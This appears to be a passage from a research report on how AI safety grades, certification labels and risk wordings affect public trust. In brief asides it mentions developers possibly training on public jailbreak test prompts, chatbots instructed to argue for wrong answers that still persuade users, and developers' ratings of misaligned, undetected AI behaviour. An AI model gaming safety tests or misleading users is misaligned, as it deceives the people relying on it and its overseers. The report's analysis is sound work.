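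### Are grades worth having?

Grades make systems comparable, which developers' own reports often do not. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. They add that companies tended to report a narrow selection of tests, which differed between companies. AILuminate's grades, even with their errors, are more useful to a buyer than such reports because every chatbot in a given test gets comparable prompts and the same judge.

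The evidence that grades push companies to improve is weaker. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the July index and earned praise for a more detailed safety framework, but nobody has shown that it wrote the framework because of the index. Public grades did not prevent the top three companies and Meta from weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports.

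When companies respond to a grade, they may improve only what it measures. The institute lists steps companies can take to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblower policy. Such a policy could protect employees who report a danger, but it could also go unused. MLCommons uses private prompts to guard against this kind of gaming, but the jailbreak test drew its 1,200 prompts from the public practice set, so some developers may already have trained on them. Keeping prompts private also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good.

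A grade is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. It is a poor basis for declaring a product safe, because the cut-offs are conventions and the uncertainty disappears when a percentage becomes a word. Publishers can put much of the missing information next to the grade. A company whose chatbot had dropped from Good to Poor could write:

"In the October 2025 AILuminate draft test, our chatbot was graded Good on plain hazardous prompts and Poor on disguised ones. It gave harmful responses to about 1 in 6 of the plain prompts and half of the disguised ones, and did worst on suicide and self-harm. An automated judge that makes many mistakes counted the failures, so the true rates could be quite different."

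## Testing whether labels help people judge AI products

A certification label tells users that a product has passed a stated assessment. A graded label has several ranks, such as letters or colours. Researchers can ask whether a label raises people's trust, or whether it helps them tell better systems from worse ones. For example, people might rate their trust in two systems from 0 to 100, where one system makes far more mistakes than the other.

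| What people see | Trust in the good system | Trust in the bad system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| The same seal on both | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| A green label on one and a red label on the other | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The seal raises average trust from 49 to 59 but makes people no better at choosing between the systems, so measuring only trust would make the seal look like a success. The coloured labels lower average trust to 45 but make it easy to pick out the better system.

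### Studies in which a seal raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample representative by age and gender. Each respondent picked a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as diagnosing illness, and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss mark for digital services, and asked respondents to rate both uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

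| Rating | Before | With the label | Increase | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 | 0.27 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 0.48 |

The effect size is the average increase divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the increase varied between people. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had more effect when the stakes were high. This is true when the increase is measured in points, but the two effect sizes for trust are almost equal. The study also had no control group that gave two ratings without seeing a label, so some of the increase may have come from respondents guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

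De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to only some participants. Their three experiments, published in September, used imaginary systems such as MyJob, which decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

- In the first experiment, with 128 people recruited mostly through social media, a simple seal raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point and the intention to use the system by 1.1 points.
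- The second, with 232 people, compared the simple seal with one that also listed seven European principles for trustworthy AI. The simple seal raised the intention to use MyJob by 2.2 points and the longer one by 2.5. The longer one also raised trust by about half a point more.
- The third used a sample of 846 people chosen to represent the British population. The longer seal again raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point, but it raised the intention to use the system by little more than half a point. The effect was about the same for high-stakes systems as for music and television recommendations.

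None of this shows that people understood what the seal certified. MyJob is fictional and has no error rate, so nobody could trust it too much or too little. Participants read that experts had checked the system against certain criteria, but not how the experts tested it or how well it did. The longer seal named the principles without giving any results, and people trusted it more. A company that put the same seal and explanation on a bad product would presumably get the same increase in trust.

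### Studies in which a seal made little difference

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification, but they understood seals for verification least.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mathematical proof would impress people more than an ordinary certificate. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. Some got a human adviser, and the rest got a program that came with either no assurance, a certificate from the well-known testing organisation TÜV, or a proof that it followed clients' preferences.

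| Program | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

The differences in trust and investment could easily be due to chance. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it, but a test suited to such uneven data found no reliable difference either. The only clear increase was in how confident participants with the verified program were that they knew how it worked. The researchers did not check whether they did.

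The wording may explain part of the difference from the MyJob experiments. Tausch and colleagues told people that the certificate did not ensure that the program worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that it followed appropriate processes. If such caveats are enough to stop a seal from raising trust, some of the increase in other studies probably came from people thinking the seal guaranteed more than it did. None of these experiments compared the same seal with and without the caveats, so this is a guess.

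Changing a single word in a label seems to matter even less. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" had no detectable effect on general trust or on how capable people thought it was. The word "trustworthy" did make the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent, but neither impression is evidence of safety.

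Experience can also weaken the effect of a certification seal. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but these effects diminished once they had used the system. This is more reassuring for products that make frequent, visible mistakes than for robotaxis, whose serious failures are rare.

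### A market with bad products in it

Economists use the phrase "market for lemons" (bad products) for a market in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot recognise good products will not pay extra for them, so the sellers of good products may leave the market.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind. They recruited 330 people to make 30 decisions each: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every correct answer and learned after each round whether they had been right.

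Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, but participants weren't told how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy scores, which were about 90 percent for every good system and a third of the lemons, and about 65 percent for the remaining lemons. The scores greatly overstated every lemon's performance, but they still helped people tell good systems from lemons.

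The middle columns of the table follow from these rates. The last comes from the experiment.

| Lemons out of ten | Correct if the buyer picks any system | Correct if the buyer picks one with a high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55 percent right on their own. With six lemons, the scores therefore made using the AI better than working alone, when it would otherwise have been worse. With nine, even a buyer who used the scores perfectly would have done better working alone. Yet participants in that market delegated about a third of their decisions to the AI, whether or not they saw scores.

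The scores changed which AI systems people chose but had no detectable effect on how often they used AI. Measuring only willingness to use AI would have made the scores look useless, although they added about one correct answer in ten when lemons were not too common.

In the market with nine low-quality systems and one good one, thirty people also saw a data-quality score that identified the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw no scores. But they used the good system for only 58 percent of their decisions, so they earned nearly a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust could explain this.

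Experience was a poor substitute for labels. Without scores, people overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over 30 rounds.

This is the best evidence here that a label can improve judgement, because people lost money when they judged wrongly. But the market was much simpler than a real one. All the scores came from the researchers, every system cost the same, and the lemons did worse on yes-or-no questions than a coin toss would. The experiment also had no robustness score, so it does not show whether people could use one.

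### Coloured labels

A label with ranks can warn people about a product as well as recommend it. The Nutri-Score, a European food label that grades nutritional value, inspired two experiments at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell with each higher level. People trusted products more when the label used text, but would pay more for a higher level when the label used a picture.

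The follow-up study, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), used a red, yellow and green label for overall trustworthiness. The 100 participants read short descriptions of seven European criteria and learned that the colour showed how well a product met all of them together. Their ratings for trust, acceptance and intention to use rose as the colour went from red to green. Advertising slogans had no effect, and the label did not affect what people thought of the brand.

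People therefore understood which way the scale ran and applied it to individual products, which a seal that looks the same on every product cannot show. But Pfeuffer set no thresholds for the colours and assigned them to the pictures at random, explaining that objective criteria for such a label do not yet exist. The experiment shows that people follow the colour, so a green light on a bad product would probably mislead them as much as a correct one would inform them.

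People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly responded more strongly to the colours, giving green products higher ratings and red ones lower. Pfeuffer suggests that people may need some knowledge of AI to benefit from a label. If so, the label would be least useful to the people who most need help. Pfeuffer warns, however, that the difference in responses may partly be an artefact of the already low ratings for red products.

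In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a label modelled on the EU's energy label. It gives a model an overall letter and separate colour-coded figures for accuracy, robustness, running time and power use. They interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers, engineers and others who worked with AI, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary shoppers. Even so, one interviewee thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinated, but it referred to how well an image classifier works on altered pictures. Another asked what a green symbol meant for them.

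Several wanted to know how the overall letter was calculated, and with good reason:

| | Model graded A | Model graded C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per picture (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |

The model with the better grade makes about twice as many mistakes and performs worse on altered pictures, but it gets an A because it is faster and uses much less energy. That trade-off may be sensible for a company sorting millions of holiday photographs, but someone choosing a model to read road signs could easily take the A to mean that it is safer. The label can be adjusted to a user's priorities, which several interviewees liked, but two buyers might then see different grades for the same model.

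The label also changed what people talked about. Interviewees hardly mentioned energy when describing what they needed from AI, but discussed it readily after seeing it on the label. A label that left out robustness would probably direct attention away from it.

### How labels mislead

People often assume that a seal for one property covers others. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered business and security practices but also raised shoppers' expectations of the products. The Swiss Digital Trust Label is easy to misread in a similar way. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and "reliability" includes keeping the service running. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the label includes no measure of accuracy, and some feared that this could lead to "blind trust".

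The names of the criteria were a problem too. The definition of "security" matched what 11 of the 12 interviewees had expected, but only two had expected what "fair user interaction" covered. In the survey, just 55 percent of respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, although 81 percent would rather use an AI system that had it.

A missing label could mean that a product failed the assessment or that nobody assessed it. In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate label. If labels are voluntary, a company whose product would get a red light can therefore do better by leaving the label off. Pfeuffer concludes that labels should be compulsory.

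De Almeida and colleagues found the opposite problem. People who saw one system with a seal trusted another system less if it had none, which could harm a good product from a company that can't afford certification. But the researchers told participants that the second system "has not received a certification label", and shoppers may not notice a missing seal unless somebody points it out. Half of the participants also seem to have rated the unlabelled system first, and the order made no detectable difference, which is odd if seeing the seal caused the drop in trust.

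Any organisation can design a seal, even for its own products. An outside issuer is better, but buyers still need to find out what it checked. *What is the "Trustworthy AI – by Know Center" Seal of Quality?* describes a mark that Know Center, an Austrian research centre, awards to AI tools, services, systems and models under its own assessment guideline. Someone who sees only the words "Trustworthy AI" can't tell what that guideline requires. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves, and nearly half worried that an outside authority might be biased or take bribes. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees compared the prospect of many competing seals to organic food, which has so many that shoppers can hardly tell them apart.

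The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, but software can change much faster, as Waymo's does. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay people. The lay people preferred annual checks, while the experts wanted checks tied to updates. The experts' approach suits learned software better, because software updated the day after an annual check could carry an outdated seal for a year. A label should at least show which version was tested and when.

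### Official labels and declarations

The Swiss label comes from a non-profit foundation, and companies apply for it voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires something closer to an official statement of robustness. Under Articles 13 and 15, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and what levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested it for. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could make it perform worse.

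Such a declaration could contain much of what a good safety claim needs. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a job applicant may never see them. High-risk systems must also carry the CE mark, which has no grades and shows only that the provider declares that the product complies with EU law. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess compliance themselves.

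These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so buyers can't assume that a product already comes with such a declaration.

The Act also requires some labels that are unrelated to quality and so don't help people judge how well a system works. Erlei and colleagues explain that providers must disclose when people are dealing with an AI system, and that AI-generated content must be labeled. For rules about quality, they suggest that a few simple, enforceable disclosures may work better than detailed reports.

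### How to test a label before using it

An organisation that plans to introduce a label, or to put a grade such as AILuminate's on a product page, could test it in six steps:

1. **Include bad products.** Use systems whose failure rates are already known, and make some of them bad. At least one bad system should qualify for the label because its faults lie outside what the label covers. A model that passes tests in fog but fails against stickers would do.
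2. **Compare the label with an empty seal.** Show some people no label, some the proposed label, and some an equally attractive seal that says nothing specific. If the empty seal raises trust just as much, the content of the label is not responsible.
3. **Measure choices.** Let people pick between a better and a worse system, with money depending on the result, and count how often they pick the better one. If 60 percent do so without the label, a test that is 80 percent likely to detect a rise to 70 percent needs about 360 people in each group, each making one choice. Ratings alone are not enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), for example, warnings made people think less of a flattering chatbot but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them.
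4. **Ask what the label covers.** Questions could include "Has anyone tested this system against stickers on signs?" and "Does this label apply to next month's version?" Include lay people who know little about AI, and report their answers separately.
5. **Test missing labels.** Tell some people that a product failed the assessment, tell others that nobody has assessed it, and leave the rest to notice for themselves that it has no label. Then compare how they rate it.
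6. **Return later.** Ask the same people again after they have used the product for several weeks, and after an update that makes some of the systems worse. People should then rely less on those systems, even if the old label is still there.

Before the test, the organisation should decide what result would make it drop or redesign the label. A sensible rule is to reject any label that raises trust in bad products as much as in good ones, however popular it is.

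## Putting probabilities, guarantees and warnings into words

A safety label needs a few sentences to explain what it means, and most safety claims have no label. Much of the research on how to word such sentences comes from medicine, where doctors have long had to explain risks to patients.

### Percentages, counts and comparisons

Suppose 1 percent of the women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6 percent of healthy women. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. This chance is easier to work out with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so only 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer.

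In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), students solved 16 percent of problems like this one when the information came as percentages and 46 percent when it came as natural frequencies. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that the same change raised the share of correct answers from about 4 to 24 percent, so most people still get these problems wrong even with natural frequencies. Counts are most useful when readers have to combine several rates, for example to work out how many of a skin-cancer app's alarms are false. For a single rate, "3 in 100" has less of an advantage over "3 percent", but the writer has to say 100 of what.

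Relative figures can cause needless alarm. In 1995 British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. In absolute terms, the risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

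Waymo's "95% fewer" is also a relative figure. It compares about 3 serious-injury crashes with the 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance, which is equal to 54 million five-mile trips. The table shows this record in four formats.

| Format | Statement | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "0.000006% of five-mile trips involve a serious crash" | Almost everything, because few people can picture such a small number |
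| Count | "3 serious crashes in 54 million five-mile trips" | That human drivers would have had 58, and that chance could easily have made the 3 a 1 or a 6 |
| Relative risk | "95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers" | How rare these crashes are in the first place |
| Words | "Serious crashes are very rare" | That this is true of human drivers too |

For a single five-mile trip, the 95 percent reduction lowers the chance of a serious crash from about 1 in a million to 1 in 18 million. Someone deciding how to get home tonight could reasonably ignore that difference, but a city deciding whether to allow thousands of the cars should not ignore 55 fewer serious crashes. Both readers need the count and the comparison.

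Readers can also misjudge a percentage if they assume the wrong denominator. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5's safeguards, which pass some questions to a less capable model, trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. At a rate of 5 percent, someone with 20 independent sessions a month would have a 64 percent chance of triggering them at least once that month. The figure also includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to step in, so it is not an error rate.

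### What people understand by "unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Patients also interpret these words differently, and they tend to overestimate the risk. In Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), people taking statins who read that constipation was a "common" side effect put the chance at 34 percent on average, while those who read the actual figure of 2.5 percent put it at 8 percent. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18 percent with the word and 2 percent with the number.

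The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines its probability terms numerically, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10 percent. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that many readers across 24 countries interpreted these terms differently from the definitions. Their interpretations were closer when the numerical range appeared right beside the phrase, so a definition in an appendix is not enough.

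Companies may fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The experiments used topics such as migration and unemployment, so a company describing its own product might lose more trust, or less, but the results give it little reason to leave out the range.

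### Specific warnings and general disclaimers

Many chatbots display a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more specific information works better for health questions. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual notice. The other four first read cards, each describing a risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Two groups read about risks specific to health, and two about AI risks in general. One group of each kind also learned why the problems arise, for example because chatbots generate text from probabilities. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

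Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.13 with the notice alone and 2.73 after the cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones, but explaining the causes made no clear difference. The cards also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This is not necessarily a failure, because among people who saw only the notice, those who understood chatbots less were more trusting and more confident. The cards ought to have made some people like them less sure.

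More seriously, no professional had checked the five chatbot answers, so nobody knows whether lower trust in them was an improvement. Every group also saw a notice, so the study can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. By that reasoning, a card about wrong drug doses should add "check the dose with a pharmacist".

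Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers can backfire by making an AI system seem honest, but the evidence is thin. The study had only 52 respondents, mostly well educated, who gave 378 ratings of short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Passages with no disclaimer still got an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The evidence that disclaimers raise trust comes from written comments, including one from a person who felt reassured that the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

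*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a larger test of a warning about robustness, in which 418 British participants judged an AI system's predictions for 15 pictures of skin lesions. Beforehand, one group received little information about the system. Another saw examples of its predictions and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the result a great deal. The warned group trusted the predictions more, rating its trust at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the group with little information. It also estimated their accuracy to be higher (75 against 69).

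The warning may not have caused the increase. A third group saw similar examples without the warning, and its ratings did not differ reliably from the warned group's. Perhaps any fuller explanation makes a system seem more familiar. The study also did not test whether people would distrust the prediction for a blurred picture, which was the point of the warning. Which 15 cases people saw explained more of the variation in their ratings than anything they had read beforehand.

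### Reading "85 percent confident"

A chatbot can instead attach a different warning to each answer, based on its confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight people designs in which a chatbot reported 85 or 30 percent confidence. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean the system had already checked its answer, which would make further checking seem unnecessary. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

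Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. Of these, 79 percent considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. They more often looked for other information online or read the sources.

In the main experiment, 5,151 Americans each saw one answer about gardening, mathematics or a drug dose. The researchers randomly paired right and wrong answers with high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They were no better at spotting wrong answers. They rated these only about 0.15 points below right ones, even though one wrong answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no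 longer had a detectable effect on their trust.

Because the confidence levels were random, this experiment shows how much such signals sway people, but not whether accurate signals would help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person told an AI system which pieces to place. With the system's usual messages and no view of the board, people accepted 78 percent of the wrong placements. Other participants saw messages that described each piece precisely and expressed doubt about placements the researchers knew to be wrong. They accepted 36 percent of the wrong placements and 74 percent of the right ones.

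A real system cannot identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues based warnings on the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying mistakes, the warnings could do more harm than good. Before displaying a confidence level, a company should therefore test whether low-confidence answers are wrong more often than high-confidence ones.

People also have trouble recognising a bad adviser on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult questions with chatbots that were instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a chatbot that was always right 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback,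 the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 percent.

Across these experiments, finding out whether a system was right affected trust much more than most wording did. Specific warnings lowered trust in the health experiment but not in the skin-lesion study, possibly because the health cards showed a series of bad answers, while the skin-lesion warning was a small part of a long introduction that also described the benefits of medical AI. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. The puzzle experiment offers the best evidence that a warning can improve judgement, because it measured right and wrong decisions separately.

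### Explaining a mathematical guarantee

No published experiment seems to have tested what lay people understand when they read a robustness certificate. The nearest well-studied guarantee is differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Its mathematics overlaps with that of robustness certificates, and Cullen and colleagues list it among the ways to derive certificates for randomised smoothing.

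The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on a parameter, ε. For any set of possible results,

P(result with a person's data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more protection.

Systems described as "differentially private" can offer different levels of protection, depending on a parameter ε. Suppose a company uses such a system to publish noisy results from a staff survey. If an employee does not take part, 38 of 100 possible versions of the results would lead the manager to believe that the employee had complained, and 62 would not. If the employee takes part and complains, the 62 can shrink by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With an ε of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so at most 62 versions would point to the employee. With an ε of 2, the factor is about 7.4, and up to 92 versions could point to the employee.

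In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of ε on 963 people. Explanations that gave the odds worked better than sample results or a standard description that left ε out. People told about ε were more willing to share their data than those who read the standard description, but less willing as the guaranteed protection got weaker.

Descriptions without such details can create false expectations. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *"I Need a Better Description"*, surveyed 2,424 people, using descriptions of differential privacy like those published by companies and the media. Different descriptions led people to expect protection against different leaks, and some of these expectations would be wrong for some systems. For example, a hacker who breaks into the company can get people's true answers if the company collects them and adds noise only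 when it publishes statistics, but not if each phone adds noise before sending the data.

"Certified robust" is likely to cause the same confusion unless the company names the attack. Counts should help too, as in "for 82 of 100 photographs like these, the label is right and no change this small can alter it". Explaining "this small" is harder, because most people understand the odds in the privacy study but not a distance of 0.14 between two pictures. A company could show the largest change that the certificate covers next to a sticker that it doesn't cover, but someone would have to test whether readers understand the comparison. Readers might also assume that a certified label must be correct.

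### "Low" and "very low" risk

AI developers describe the most important risks in words. Anthropic (2025) called the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions nobody asked for, "very low, but not completely negligible". In June 2026, the summary of a system card for newer models described the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days after announcing the models, because the summary did not match the card's main text.

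Two months later, the rating changed to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported this as an increase in risk. In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Both descriptions can be correct. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. After a worrying incident, it still thinks this is probably right but sees a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is now

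0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. The risk has risen more than tenfold, although the company's most likely estimate has not changed. A move from "very low" to "low" can't convey any of this.

The wording also makes the argument hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four subclaims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", and none of their headings gives a number. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the overall claim as a convergence of the four.

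Whether four such arguments together justify "very unlikely" depends on what probabilities the words stand for and whether the arguments share a weakness. Suppose "unlikely" leaves a 20 percent chance that an argument is wrong, and "somewhat unlikely" leaves 35 percent. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.5 percent. If they share a weakness, that chance could be as high as 20 percent.

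Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether METR and Anthropic mean the same thing by "low".

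A rating may also hold only under certain conditions. In another document, Anthropic calls one kind of harm "very unlikely" but says it would be "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. Someone who remembers only "very unlikely" would not know that the harm would become more likely if AI models were used this way.

Comparing developers is harder still. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not allow the release of a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news brief, reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A reader who compares the two labels directly could easily conclude, without good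 grounds, that OpenAI's models are more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that even its own two safety frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

One reasonable case for avoiding numbers is that, as Burton and Herd argue, people sometimes know too little to give a reliable probability. In such cases, "0.03 percent" would suggest a precision that nobody has, and newspapers would probably repeat it without the caveats.

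However, experts can put rough numbers on such judgements. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts about 24 AI risks and had them divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. These opinions may be wrong, but readers can see what the experts think. A developer could likewise write "low (in our judgement, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year)". A range this wide may be embarrassing to publish, but writing only "low" would hide the same uncertainty. If the developer can't defend even a wide range, it should say so instead of choosing a reassuring word.

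### A checklist for testing the wording

A good statement gives the denominator, a comparison, the conditions, the uncertainty and what the reader can do. Most of the evidence for these elements comes from separate experiments, many of them outside AI, so a company should test the complete statement on lay readers before publishing it. As with labels, it should also show a second group a version with much worse results, and change the wording if they trust the product as much as the first group does.

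The table uses invented figures for a phone app that checks moles for melanoma.

| Element | Wording | Question for test readers |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "Of 1,000 photographs of melanomas, the app called 50 harmless." | If 200 people photograph a melanoma, about how many will the app wrongly reassure? |
| Comparison | "The previous version missed 80 of the same 1,000." | How many more melanomas does the new version find per 1,000? |
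| Conditions | "We used sharp photographs taken in clinics. Blur or poor light can change the result." | Does the figure apply to a blurred photograph taken at home? |
| Uncertainty | "In another test like this one, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 65 missed per 1,000." | Would 60 missed melanomas per 1,000 be a surprise? Would 200? |
| What to do | "Retake blurred photographs. If a mole is changing, see a doctor, whatever the app says." | The app calls a changing mole harmless. What would you do next? |

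## Updating a published claim, and whether public confidence follows the record

A company may correctly report that its mole-checking app misses 50 of 1,000 melanomas, then release an update within a month that makes the app miss 90. Somebody then has to notice the change and tell the people who relied on the old figure.

### What can make a true claim false

The table uses the road-sign model from earlier sections.

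| Event | Sign to watch for | Correction owed to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | A new version number, or worse results when testers repeat the old tests | Mark the old figure with its version, and give none for the new version until testers have repeated the tests |
| The product moves to a new setting | Use outside the conditions in the claim, such as a first winter with snow | Say that the figure does not apply there, and publish a separate one when there is enough data |
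| The inputs drift | A different mix of pictures, or more failures than the claim predicts | Publish the new rate, when the change began and whom it affects |
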